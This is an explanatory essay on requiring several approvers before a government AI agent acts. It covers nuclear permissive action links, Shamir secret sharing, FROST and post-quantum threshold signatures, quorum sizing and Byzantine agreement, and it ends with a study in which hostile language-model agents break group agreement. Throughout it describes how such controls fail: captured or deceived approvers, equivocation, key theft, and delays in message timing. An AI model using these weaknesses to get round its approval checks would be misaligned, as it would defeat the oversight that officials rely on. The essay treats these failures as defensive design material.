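Designers face the danger that operators who fear being blocked from acting may disable a safeguard while leaving it in place. An inspector who checked only whether the Minuteman force had locks would have found them. A better test would have been whether a crew could enable its missiles without receiving anything from outside.

### Who can replace the lock, and who has the code

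The lesson Bellovin drew from PALs for computer security is to find the one path that every use of a system must take and block unauthorized use there. The analogy is useful, but software is much easier to replace than a warhead. An administrator who controls a computer can often install a version of a program that lacks the approval check, while a soldier guarding a bomb cannot build another that lacks the lock.

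Suppose an office requires two managers to approve each transfer. If only the office's payment program enforces the rule, an administrator could change the program or send instructions to the bank some other way. Neither would work if the bank's own system rejected any transfer without both approvals. The check has to be in a system that the person it restrains cannot replace. A check inside a government AI agent would have the same weakness as the office's program if an official could substitute another agent.

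Even a lock that cannot be replaced restrains only people who lack the code. Wiesner pointed out that commanders could keep the PAL codes at any level of the chain of command. They could give a code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the lock. Depending on who held the code, troops might have to wait for a distant headquarters, or an officer on the spot could decide. General Maxwell Taylor noted in a memorandum in the National Security Archive that the locks' designers needed to know who would hold the code.

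Extra copies of a code also weaken the lock. If ten people each hold the whole code, the lock follows a 1-of-10 rule. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of capturing each holder, as in the earlier examples, has a 65% chance of capturing at least one.

A lock also does not restrain the people who distribute its codes. Senior officers had access to the missile codes, according to Bellovin, so the switches restrained the crews below them. Bellovin also quotes a general who served under Thomas Power, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, and worried that Power "was not stable". A lock would not have addressed that worry if Power held the code.

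### Relying on people instead

The United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", a phrase Bellovin quotes. By his account, they divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. This arrangement has two advantages: the chains of command are separate, and a missing code cannot block a launch. But it depends on the watchers being present and willing to refuse.

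The United States made a similar choice for its submarines, which relied on crew procedures for decades and had a coded control system by 1997. Enemy troops or an ally could not easily seize a missile at sea, so a lock was less necessary. Sending a code to a submarine is also difficult. Bellovin says that messages on the extremely low frequencies that reach submerged boats travel at one bit per minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to arrive, and the people at headquarters might be killed before they could send it.

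## Dividing a cryptographic key among several holders

A digital signature can do a similar job to a permissive action link for actions that computers carry out. The designer gives the computer a public key and programs it to reject any instruction without a valid signature.

A signature scheme uses two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly work out the private key. If someone changes a single word of the message, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly that text. It doesn't show who used the key, because a stolen copy works as well as the original.

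If one official holds the private key, the system follows a 1-of-1 rule. Dividing the key among several officials can turn this into a k-of-n rule, depending on how the key is divided.

### Why cutting up a key fails

A key cut into pieces has the same weakness as a split PAL code. Someone with half of a 128-bit key has 2^64 possibilities left to try, which a well-funded attacker could search. Losing any one piece also means losing the key.

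Physical locks become unmanageable as the group grows. Shamir opened his 1979 paper with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Each of the 462 possible groups of five would need a lock that none of its members could open but any other scientist could. Each scientist would have to carry a key for every group of five that could be formed from the other ten, which makes 252 keys.

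### Shamir's secret sharing

Secret sharing divides a secret into shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Shamir's version for k = 2 uses the fact that two points determine a line but one point does not. A dealer, the person or machine that creates the shares, draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, then gives each holder a different point on the line.

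The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Real systems use primes with dozens of digits, but 17 is enough for an example. With a secret of 5 and a random slope of 3, the line is

$$f(x) = 5 + 3x \pmod{17}$$

The three holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 want to recover the secret. They multiply each share by a weight that depends only on which holders are taking part:

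$$\lambda_1 = \frac{3}{3-1} = \frac{3}{2} \equiv 10, \qquad \lambda_3 = \frac{1}{1-3} = -\frac{1}{2} \equiv 8 \pmod{17}$$

The fractions become whole numbers because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1, so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9. The holders then add the weighted shares:

$$10 \times 8 + 8 \times 14 = 192 = 11 \times 17 + 5$$

The remainder is 5, the secret.

Working alone, holder 1 knows only that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 8, a secret of 5 with a slope of 3, and a secret of 16 with a slope of 9, since 16 + 9 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power would narrow them down. The remainders are essential because with ordinary whole numbers and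 an upward slope, holder 1 could tell that the secret was less than 8.

A higher threshold needs a curve with more random coefficients. For k = 3 the formula has an x² term, and in general the highest power is k − 1. No share is longer than the secret, and the dealer can add a holder by calculating another point, without changing the existing shares. In the same year, George Blakley independently published a different scheme, which Shamir described as somewhat less efficient.

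Holders can also have unequal numbers of shares. In Shamir's example of a company that needs three shares to sign a check, the president could have three, each vice president two and each other executive one. The president could then sign alone, so an attacker would need to capture only the president. A concurrence rule would have to avoid giving any one authority enough shares to act alone.

### The moment when the key is whole

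Secret sharing protects a key only while it is in pieces. In Shamir's example, three company executives insert magnetic cards into a device that rebuilds the key, signs the check and erases the key. The device stores no secrets between uses, so Shamir reasoned that it needed no protection against inspection. But someone who had tampered with it could copy the key while it signed a legitimate check, and then sign anything alone. The dealer, who creates the shares, is a similar risk because the dealer sees the whole key.

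A threshold signature avoids both risks. The holders create the key together without anyone learning it. Each holder uses a share to compute a partial signature, and a coordinator combines these into one ordinary signature. The definition of a threshold scheme in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires that the parties never combine the private key in one place. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets many cryptographic standards.

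### Creating a key that nobody has seen

In distributed key generation, every holder acts as the dealer for their own secret. The group's key is the sum of these secrets, but nobody calculates it. The table shows how three holders could get the shares from the earlier example. Each row shows one holder's random line, the points they give to the others, and the point they keep.

| Random line | For holder 1 | For holder 2 | For holder 3 |
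|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1: 1 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Holder 2: 6 + 4x | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Holder 3: 15 + 14x | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The three lines add up to 5 + 3x, so the sums are valid shares of 5, although no holder has seen that number.

A dishonest holder might hand out points that do not lie on one line, and the others might not notice until they tried to sign. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check the points immediately. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Paul Feldman in which the dealer raises a fixed number g to a secret power and publishes the remainder after dividing by another prime. With g = 64 and the prime 103, a secret of 5 gives 93. The calculation is easy to do, but when the numbers are large enough, no known method lets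 an ordinary computer recover the secret from the result.

Powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps modulo 103, so the exponents follow the same arithmetic as the shares. A dealer using the line 5 + 3x publishes g^5, which is 93, and g^3, which is 9. Holder 3, whose share is 14, checks that

$$g^{14} = g^5 \times (g^3)^3 \pmod{103}$$

Both sides equal 23, because 14 = 5 + 3 × 3. A wrong share would fail the check. The number 93 is also the public key. Without a dealer, each holder publishes these numbers for their own line, and the product of all the first numbers is the group's public key.

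These checks are not enough if the rule requires all three holders to take part. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira about key holders in elections, shows how the last holder to publish can cheat. This holder waits for the others' numbers, picks a private key for the whole group, and publishes whatever number makes the group's public key match. The other holders' checks all pass, but one person now has the entire key. Benaloh and colleagues found that an earlier security proof had overlooked this attack. Requiring every holder to prove they know their own secret, without revealing it, prevents this. So does making every holder commit to their numbers before seeing anyone else's. A concurrence rule that required an executive official, a court and a legislature to agree would need one of these protections.

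Distributed key generation also burdens the people involved. Benaloh and colleagues explain that the holders must either all meet at once or return for several rounds, and that the software is so complicated that even an expert would be uncomfortable reviewing it on the day. In real elections, holders typically use identical software and press the buttons they are told to press.

In a simpler method, each holder creates a separate key pair, and only the public keys are combined. This takes about a dozen lines of code, but it requires all n private keys, so losing one can make a result unrecoverable. This happened to an association of cryptographers in its own election.

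### Signing with FROST

FROST is a threshold version of the Schnorr signature. A single Schnorr signer with private key s picks a random number r, called a nonce, to use only once, and computes R = g^r. The signer then computes a challenge c by applying a hash function to R, the public key and the message. A hash function turns any text into a number that changes unpredictably if the text changes. The signature consists of R and

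$$z = r + cs$$

A verifier checks that g^z = R · Y^c, where Y is the public key. Because the formula for z uses only addition and multiplication, several holders can each compute part of z.

Connolly and colleagues set out the signing process in two rounds:

1. The coordinator chooses at least k holders. Each generates two secret nonces, d and e, and sends the coordinator g^d and g^e.
2. The coordinator sends the chosen holders the message and the full list of these values. Each holder checks them and returns a partial signature. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and should check the result against the public key.

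Holder i's partial signature is

$$z_i = d_i + e_i\rho_i + \lambda_i s_i c$$

Here s_i is the holder's share and λ_i is the weight used earlier to recover a secret. The factor ρ_i comes from hashing the message and the list of first-round values. It ties the partial signature to that message and that group of signers, which blocks forgery attacks that worked on earlier schemes.

The small example shows why the parts add up. Suppose holders 1 and 3 sign with a challenge of 2, and their nonces, with ρ already included, are 4 and 6. Holder 1 computes 4 + 10 × 8 × 2 = 164, which is 11 modulo 17. Holder 3 computes 6 + 8 × 14 × 2 = 230, which is 9 modulo 17. The parts add up to 20, which is 3 modulo 17. Someone with the whole key, 5, and the nonce 10 would get the same answer, since 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. Software that accepts ordinary signatures of the same type will accept this one, which carries no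 sign that two people made it.

Holders must delete their nonces after signing. If a holder reuses them, an attacker can combine the equations from different signatures and solve for the holder's share.

An attacker who captures the coordinator and k − 1 holders still cannot forge a signature. Blocking one is much easier, because every holder chosen for a signing attempt must complete it, and a single refusal or faulty partial signature makes the attempt fail. The coordinator can identify who sent a faulty part and try again without that holder, but the application itself must detect when a holder sends nothing. Connolly and colleagues point to an additional protocol, ROAST, that keeps signing possible despite faulty or silent holders.

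They also recommend that holders check each message before signing it. FROST guarantees that k shares went into a signature, but a holder whose computer signs every request automatically doesn't judge whether the request should be approved, just as a launch officer who only compares codes doesn't judge whether to launch.

### Refreshing the shares

An attacker who cannot steal k shares at once might collect them over several years. Shamir proposed replacing the shares from time to time without changing the secret. The holders can do this themselves if each one splits the number zero into shares and distributes them, and everyone adds the shares they receive to their old share.

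Suppose these extra shares add up to the line 6x. Holders 1, 2 and 3 add 6, 12 and 1, which changes their shares from 8, 11 and 14 to 14, 6 and 15 modulo 17. The secret is still 5 and the public key stays the same. A thief who stole holder 1's old share and later steals holder 3's new one would calculate 10 × 8 + 8 × 15 = 200, which is 13 modulo 17 instead of 5.

Refreshing the shares works only if the holders erase their old ones, because any k shares from the same period still recover the key. This makes it hard to remove a holder. A departing official's old share is useless alongside new ones, but under a 2-of-3 rule it could still recover the key when combined with an old share that a colleague had left on a backup drive. If an attacker might already have k shares from one period, the group needs a new key.

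### Multisignature or threshold signature

A multisignature is a simpler way to enforce a k-of-n rule than dividing a key. Each approver has a separate key pair, and the system acts only after receiving valid signatures from k of them. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo call this the "trivial" accountable scheme and note that it is widely used, including for Bitcoin.

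| | Multisignature | Threshold signature such as FROST |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see which parties signed | Anyone who checks the signatures | The coordinator, but not the public |
| Changing the approvers | Every verifying system needs a new list of public keys | The holders issue new shares and keep the same public key |
| Privacy | Reveals the threshold and the signers | Reveals neither |
| Cost | Size and checking time grow with k | One ordinary signature, but key creation and signing are more complicated |

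Boneh and Komlo give an example that favors each approach. A company that divides a web server's key among several machines may want to hide how many of them an attacker must break into. A bank that requires three of five executives to approve a transfer wants to know which three approved a fraudulent transfer.

Public authorities are usually in the bank's position. If a government AI agent does something unlawful, a court or an inspector needs to know who approved it, and a multisignature provides that evidence. A log kept by a FROST coordinator would depend on the coordinator's honesty. Adding the approvers' names to the message before signing would not help either, because under a 3-of-5 rule, three captured approvers could list two innocent colleagues in place of two of themselves and still produce a valid signature.

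The threshold rule can also stop working without any visible change in the signatures. If k holders once pooled their shares and gave the resulting key to a single official, that official could sign alone from then on.

Multisignatures are also easier to run. Each authority can create its key on its own equipment and sign when it is ready, and any k signatures are enough. The signatures take little extra space. Ed25519, a common type of Schnorr signature, takes 64 bytes, so five take 320 bytes.

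The main weakness of a multisignature scheme is its list of public keys. Whoever can edit the list can appoint approvers, so changing it should require at least as many approvals as the actions it protects. A signature also shows only that a key was used, and someone may have stolen the key or its holder may have signed without understanding the request. Thieves have emptied cryptocurrency wallets that required several signatures.

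Threshold signatures make more sense when an existing system can accept only one signature, or when naming the approvers would put them in danger. For the second case, Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise in which the public cannot see who signed, but someone with a secret tracing key can find out. Zhu, Zhang and Lin (2023) object that this design is centralized, that it assumes the parties who combine and trace signatures are honest, and that nobody witnesses the tracing. Boneh and Komlo do allow for dividing the tracing key among several parties, which would reduce the dependence on one tracer. But the public would still learn who approved an action only if the holders of the tracing key agreed to reveal it, so a multisignature is the better default for decisions that officials must answer for.

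### Standards and post-quantum signatures

NIST published its call for threshold schemes on January 20, 2026, asking teams to submit specifications, open-source code and test results for public analysis. Brandão (2026), in *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, stresses that this is not a competition to select a standard. Teams first had to present a preview of their plans. NIST lists 60 previews in three rounds: 26 in January, 10 in July, and 24 in talks held between September 30 and October 13. NIST originally set October 19 as the deadline for full submissions but later decided to confirm the date only after the third round. It expects to publish an initial report around 2027.

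FROST is a published specification but not a standard. A powerful enough quantum computer could break it by working out private keys from public ones. By 2035, NIST plans to disallow its existing signature standards that have this weakness. Their threshold versions could then no longer be used on their own.

NIST's main replacement is ML-DSA, whose keys are much harder to divide among several holders. An ML-DSA signer creates a candidate signature, checks whether it is safe to release, and starts again if it isn't. Part of the check depends on the private key, so the holders have to carry out that part together without revealing their shares. Shamir shares are also hard to use because the weights that combine them can be large, and ML-DSA needs small numbers. One older approach hides the large weights under random noise. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce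 DKG* (2026), this produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes, five times the standard size, which ordinary ML-DSA software cannot accept.

Newer schemes produce signatures that ordinary software accepts, with different compromises. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) compares how many rounds of messages each scheme needs. FROST needs two. The scheme in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, needs three per signing attempt, and Niot (*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA up to 6 parties*, 2025) presented it for groups of at most six. Quorus needs 16 to 29 rounds and assumes that most holders are honest.

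TALUS, Kao and Chang's own scheme, needs one round if the holders trust a secure hardware device and two if they don't. The two-round version requires n to be at least 2k − 1. With three holders, k can be at most 2, so this version could not enforce a rule that all three branches of government must agree.

In July 2026, as TALUS was entering NIST's second preview round, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) described ways to recover its private key from signatures. Niot is also on the team behind a competing proposal, Mithril. In a revised paper, Kao and Chang prove that any scheme that builds and reveals its nonces as theirs does will leak the key after about a billion signatures. They now require a new key after about 16,000 signatures. An agent that needed 100 approvals a day would reach that limit in less than six months.

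*Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes a product extension meant to add accountability to these schemes. It attaches the signers' identities and audit data to a standard ML-DSA signature without changing its format. For now, authorities that want protection against quantum computers can avoid the difficulties of dividing an ML-DSA key by using a multisignature, in which each approver signs with an ordinary ML-DSA key. Three signatures take up about 10 kilobytes.

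## Choosing how many approvals to require

Somebody has to set k whichever kind of signature the agent's systems check. The probabilities given earlier offer one way to compare thresholds, but they rest on a guess about how likely an attacker is to capture each approver. Distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network, has a different method. The designer chooses f, the number of captured approvers the rule must withstand, and works out which values of k and n are safe as long as the attacker controls no more than f.

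The answer depends on the kind of decision. Approving or refusing a single act takes fewer approvers than choosing between orders that conflict.

### One act, yes or no

Suppose a ministry's AI agent needs approval to delete an old database, and an attacker controls f approvers. They must be too few to force the deletion by themselves, and the other n − f must be enough to approve it if it is legitimate:

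$$f + 1 \le k \le n - f$$

A threshold that meets both conditions exists only if

$$n \ge 2f + 1$$

Withstanding one captured approver takes a 2-of-3 rule, and withstanding two takes 3 of 5. These are the balanced rules that Shamir recommended.

Honest approvers can also make mistakes. Someone who sees a forged report and believes it will sign just as readily as someone who took a bribe. If the attacker can deceive e honest approvers into approving, their signatures add to the captured ones, and the threshold has to rise:

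$$k \ge f + e + 1$$

If s other approvers may be silent, k can be at most n − f − s, and the smallest workable group has 2f + e + s + 1 members. A 3-of-5 rule can therefore withstand one captured approver, one deceived approver and one silent approver at the same time. It fails if the attacker captures two approvers and deceives a third.

The number e is much harder to limit than f. Bribing five officials takes five bribes, but a single forged report may deceive all five, and then even requiring all five approvals would not help.

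### Orders that conflict

Some decisions are between two conflicting actions, rather than between acting and doing nothing. Suppose that after a disputed appointment, two people claim to be the lawful head of a ministry, and an AI agent controls the ministry's computer accounts. One order would give control of the accounts to the incumbent, and another would give it to the challenger. Either order might be legitimate, but the approval rule must never authorize both.

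Computers have a similar problem when they must agree on a clock setting or a sensor reading and some of them are faulty. A computer that crashes only stops sending messages, but one with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way. The most troublesome behavior is equivocation, which means sending different messages to different parties. An approver who signs two conflicting orders is also equivocating.

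*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) worked out how many computers it takes to reach agreement despite such faults. It proved that three aren't enough if one of them is faulty. According to Lamport's note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three were enough, presumably because the two good computers could outvote the faulty one.

Two years later the same researchers retold the result as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport recalls in his note on the paper that the generals were going to be Albanian until a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

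In the story, a commander and two lieutenants are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. One of the three is a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander. Lieutenant 2 then reports that the commander told him to retreat. Someone is lying, and there are two possibilities:

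- Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. The commander is loyal and ordered an attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- The commander is the traitor and sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he will do the same thing and attack.

Lieutenant 2 can reason the same way about the order he received. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 is loyal and retreats while Lieutenant 1 attacks, which is the outcome the generals had to avoid.

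Pease and colleagues proved that agreement remains impossible even if the parties can exchange messages forever. In his lecture notes, Roughgarden (2021) gives the intuition that an honest party may be able to tell that one of the other two is faulty, but not which one, because either could be framing the other.

Larger groups have the same difficulty if a third of their members are traitors. Lamport and colleagues show this by contradiction. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could cope with one, because each could act as three of the nine. Three generals cannot do this, so nine cannot either. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 generals to withstand f traitors.

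Four generals can withstand one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the others what he received, and each then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends conflicting orders, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same decision. When there is no majority, they all retreat by default.

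### Why two quorums must share an honest approver

The generals in this story send unsigned messages, so a traitor can misreport what someone else said. Signed orders prevent this because nobody can forge an honest approver's signature. But 3f + 1 still applies to signed orders if the agent acts as soon as it receives k signatures, without finding out what else the approvers have signed.

A quorum is any set of approvers large enough to authorize an act. Two quorums of k approvers drawn from n people must share at least 2k − n members, because they have 2k places and only n people to fill them. If all the shared members are captured, they can sign two conflicting orders. *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, by Malkhi and Reiter, was the first study of quorums whose members may misbehave in arbitrary ways, including this one.

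To prevent it, at least one person in the overlap must be honest, and honest approvers must follow a rule never to sign two conflicting orders. With f captured approvers, the overlap needs at least f + 1 people:

$$2k - n \ge f + 1$$

The captured approvers must also be unable to block an order by refusing to sign, so k is still at most n − f. Putting the largest allowed k into the overlap condition gives

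$$2(n - f) - n \ge f + 1, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge 3f + 1$$

The table shows the smallest groups that meet both conditions. The last column uses the earlier illustrative assumption that each approver independently has a 10% chance of being captured.

| Approvers (n) | Threshold (k) | Captures withstood (f) | Smallest overlap | Chance of more than f captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5.2% |
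| 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1.3% |

The 3-of-5 rule did well for single acts but does badly here. Two groups of three can overlap in just one person, so one captured approver may be able to help authorize both orders. Requiring 4 of 5 approvals fixes this, but the rule then withstands only one captured approver, and a 3-of-4 rule can do the same with fewer people.

A fourth approver also gives the attacker another target. The chance that at least two approvers are captured is 2.8% in a group of three and 5.2% in a group of four. Under 3 of 4, an attacker who captures two approvers can block an act, but forcing a single act requires capturing at least three, and the chance of that is only 0.4%. A designer who is sure that conflicting orders will never arise may reasonably prefer 2 of 3.

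### Three authorities and a fourth

Suppose an executive official, a court and a legislature must decide who controls a ministry's accounts. The court believes the incumbent is the lawful minister, and the legislature believes the challenger is. An attacker has captured the executive official.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, both orders are valid once the official signs them, because the court has also signed the incumbent's order and the legislature has signed the challenger's.

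Under a 3-of-3 rule, the two orders cannot both pass, because the court and the legislature would each have to sign both. But the official can now block any order by refusing to sign, even if the court and the legislature agree on it.

Adding a fourth authority, such as an independent auditor, and requiring three signatures solves both problems. Two conflicting orders would need six signatures in total. The official can sign both orders, but the three honest authorities will each sign only one, which makes five signatures. If the honest authorities all agree, their three signatures are enough without the official.

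The official can still affect the outcome when the honest authorities disagree. If the court and the auditor support the incumbent and the legislature supports the challenger, the official can give the incumbent's order the last approval it needs or leave both orders short. The guarantee against blocking covers only orders that all the honest authorities support.

Double authorization also requires the court and the legislature to disagree. If both support the incumbent, the challenger's order has only the official's signature, and a 2-of-3 rule works well. The attacker could try to create a disagreement by showing the court and the legislature different evidence. Without such deception, the danger is limited to disputes in which honest authorities would approve incompatible orders.

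Even then, a single agent with a reliable record of its orders can refuse the order for the challenger once it has given control to the incumbent, however many valid signatures the second order has. The captured official may influence the outcome by choosing which order to complete first, but only one will take effect.

Many unconnected copies of the agent cannot do this. If one copy receives the incumbent's order and another receives the challenger's, both orders carry enough valid signatures, so neither copy has a reason to refuse. Each claimant could end up controlling half the ministry's accounts. The copies need a shared record to check before acting, and a copy that can't reach the record should refuse any order that might conflict with another.

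### How long to wait for an answer

Copies that share a record don't have to rely on approvers to detect a conflict. If there is no shared record, whether three authorities are enough depends on how quickly those authorities can compare what they have signed.

Signatures solve the three-generals problem if every message arrives within a known time. The lieutenants show each other the signed orders they received. If the commander signed both "attack" and "retreat", they see both orders and follow the same default.

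A traitor can still exploit the deadline. Suppose the approvers have two days to compare orders. A captured leader says nothing on the first day, then sends a signed order to the court just before the second day ends. The court accepts the order but has no time to forward it to the legislature, which has received no order.

In 1983, Danny Dolev and H. Raymond Strong published a protocol that closes this gap by requiring more signatures on later messages, as the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains. An order arriving on the first day needs only the leader's signature, but one arriving on the second day needs signatures from two different parties. If at most one party is captured, at least one of the two signers is honest and has already sent the order to everyone. To withstand f captures, the exchange lasts f + 1 rounds. In an earlier paper, *Polynomial Algorithms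 for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds.

The Dolev–Strong protocol lets honest parties agree on a leader's message no matter how many others are captured, but only if those honest parties follow the exchange as it happens. An AI agent that receives a bundle of signatures afterwards cannot tell whether they arrived on time, and an approver cannot prove that they did. Decentralized Thoughts notes that the protocol then fails if half or more of the approvers are captured. With known message delays, 2f + 1 approvers can agree even if f are captured, so three authorities could withstand one capture if they compared their signed orders before the agent acted.

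Authorities may not be able to count on replies arriving within a known time, because a court may be in recess or an attacker may cut its connection. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984) studied cases where the maximum delay is unknown, or where the network is unreliable for a while and then becomes reliable. They proved that withstanding f Byzantine faults in these cases takes at least 3f + 1 parties, even with signatures. If parties can stop responding but never lie, 2f + 1 are enough.

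Signatures don't help here, as the case of three authorities shows. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) describes an attack in which one faulty party tells each of the other two something different while the attacker delays the messages between them. In the ministry dispute, the official would tell the court that he supports the incumbent and tell the legislature that he supports the challenger. The court hears nothing from the legislature, but it can't wait forever, because the legislature might be the captured party and never answer. So the court eventually sides with the official and backs the incumbent, while the legislature, for the same reason, backs the challenger. The official's signed messages prove that he lied, but the court and the legislature can't compare them until after both have decided.

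A short deadline is dangerous too. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the rule treats everyone who misses the deadline as captured, it could soon count all the honest parties as faulty. An attacker may cause this deliberately by delaying honest parties' messages, which is generally easier than taking control of the parties themselves.

If there is no limit on delays, no number of approvers can guarantee a decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that a single party that stops without warning can prevent a group from ever reaching a decision, even if nobody lies and every message eventually arrives. The others cannot tell whether the missing party has stopped or is just slow.

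| What the designer can assume | Approvers needed to withstand f captures |
|---|---|
| Signed messages and a known maximum delay | 2f + 1 |
| Unsigned messages and a known maximum delay | 3f + 1 |
| Uncertain delays, with or without signatures | 3f + 1 |
| No limit on delays | No number guarantees a decision |

Agreement can still be possible in practice. Fischer and colleagues say their result shows the need for realistic timing assumptions or less demanding goals, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. The result also allows a sensible compromise in which a system guarantees that it will never authorize conflicting orders, whatever the delays, but promises a decision only once messages start getting through.

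### Keeping a record on several computers

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) showed that a system of this kind could be fast enough for everyday use. Its method keeps identical copies of a service on 3f + 1 computers to tolerate up to f faulty ones. The method could maintain the record that a government agent checks for conflicting orders.

With four computers, the method can withstand one that is faulty or under an attacker's control. One computer acts as leader, and a request goes through these steps:

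1. The leader gives the request a sequence number and sends this proposal to the other three.
2. Each computer that accepts the proposal announces this to all the others. A computer that has the proposal and two matching announcements from computers other than the leader knows that no conflicting request can get the same number under this leader.
3. It then announces that it is ready to commit. Once a computer has three such announcements, which can include its own, it carries out the request after finishing all those with lower numbers.
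4. Whoever made the request accepts the result when two computers report the same one, since at least one of them must be honest.

The computers need two rounds of announcements because the leader may fail halfway through. After the first round, one computer may have evidence that a request has enough support while the others do not. The second round ensures that at least two honest computers have this evidence before any computer acts on the request.

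Every computer also runs a timer. If a request takes too long, the computer sends a message to replace the leader, with signed evidence of the requests that had enough support. The next computer in a fixed order takes over once it has three of these reports, including its own. At least two honest computers have a record of any completed request. Since there are only four computers, at least one of the three reports must come from an honest computer with that record, and the new leader has to keep the request under the same number.

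A faulty computer cannot keep forcing leader changes by itself, because at least f + 1 computers must request one. It can waste time during its turn as leader, but at most f leaders in a row can be faulty. The computers also double their waiting time after each failed change, so a slow network eventually has enough time to finish.

Castro and Liskov tested a file system built this way and found it only 3% slower than a standard one in normal operation. Adding computers beyond 3f + 1 slows the system, and lets it withstand more faults only if the designer adds enough to raise f.

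Byzantine agreement is a poor substitute for legal judgment. It requires every honest computer to produce the same result from the same request, while a court and a legislature are separate approvers because they may reach different conclusions. Castro and Liskov also acknowledge that an authorized user can still write garbage to a shared file, even though the computers agree on the order of the writes.

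A government could therefore have legal authorities decide whether to approve each order, and have a group of at least four computers record the approved orders and reject conflicts. Three authorities might then be enough even when delays are uncertain, because the record would prevent two conflicting orders from both taking effect. Castro and Liskov assume that the computers fail independently, which would not hold if one office ran all four. They recommend giving each computer different software, a different password and a different administrator.

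### Using signatures to identify the culprit

*Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) sums up the three-party problem: when two parties accuse each other without proof, the third cannot decide whom to trust. Signatures can supply the proof. If the executive official signs one order for the incumbent and another for the challenger, anyone who has both can show that the official's key approved incompatible orders. Neither the court nor the legislature could have forged those signatures to frame the official.

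The overlap between quorums also determines how many culprits can be identified from the evidence. If two conflicting orders both pass under a 2-of-3 rule, at least one approver signed both. Under a 3-of-4 rule, at least two did, and under a 5-of-7 rule, at least three. This works only if the signatures show who signed, which is another reason to use a multisignature instead of a threshold signature that hides the signers.

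It must also be obvious when two orders conflict. In Castro and Liskov's system, two different requests conflict by definition if the same leader gives them the same number. Conflicts between government orders are harder to detect. An order to give the incumbent control of the accounts is incompatible with one to give the challenger an administrator's password, but the two may have different case numbers. An approver might also have a good reason to sign a new order after learning new facts. A workable rule would give each disputed matter a single number and require any later order to state which earlier order it replaces.

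Proof of equivocation may deter an official who expects to face an investigation, but it comes after the signing, when it may be too late to undo the harm. It may also implicate the wrong person if someone stole the official's key. And a captured approver can block an act without equivocating by failing to answer, which leaves no signature and looks much like an honest delay.

### Can groups of AI agents reach agreement?

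Some of the approvers, or the systems that collect their decisions, might themselves be AI agents. For example, a ministry could ask several models to review a proposed order before officials see it. Researchers have recently started testing whether groups of language-model agents can reach agreement when some members are hostile.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave agents about the easiest task possible. Each honest agent started with a number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the honest agents' starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any number over another. Only 41.6% of the 600 simulations run without hostile agents, using two versions of the Qwen3 model, ended in valid agreement.

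The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning the larger model's agents that some members might be hostile reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every member was honest.

When Berdoz and colleagues added hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones, even one made agreement collapse. Most failures occurred because the group ran out of time, and only rarely because the hostile agents tricked it into stopping on a bad result. But the hostile agents couldn't send different messages to different agents, so the experiment didn't test equivocation, the attack that makes the Byzantine generals' problem so difficult.

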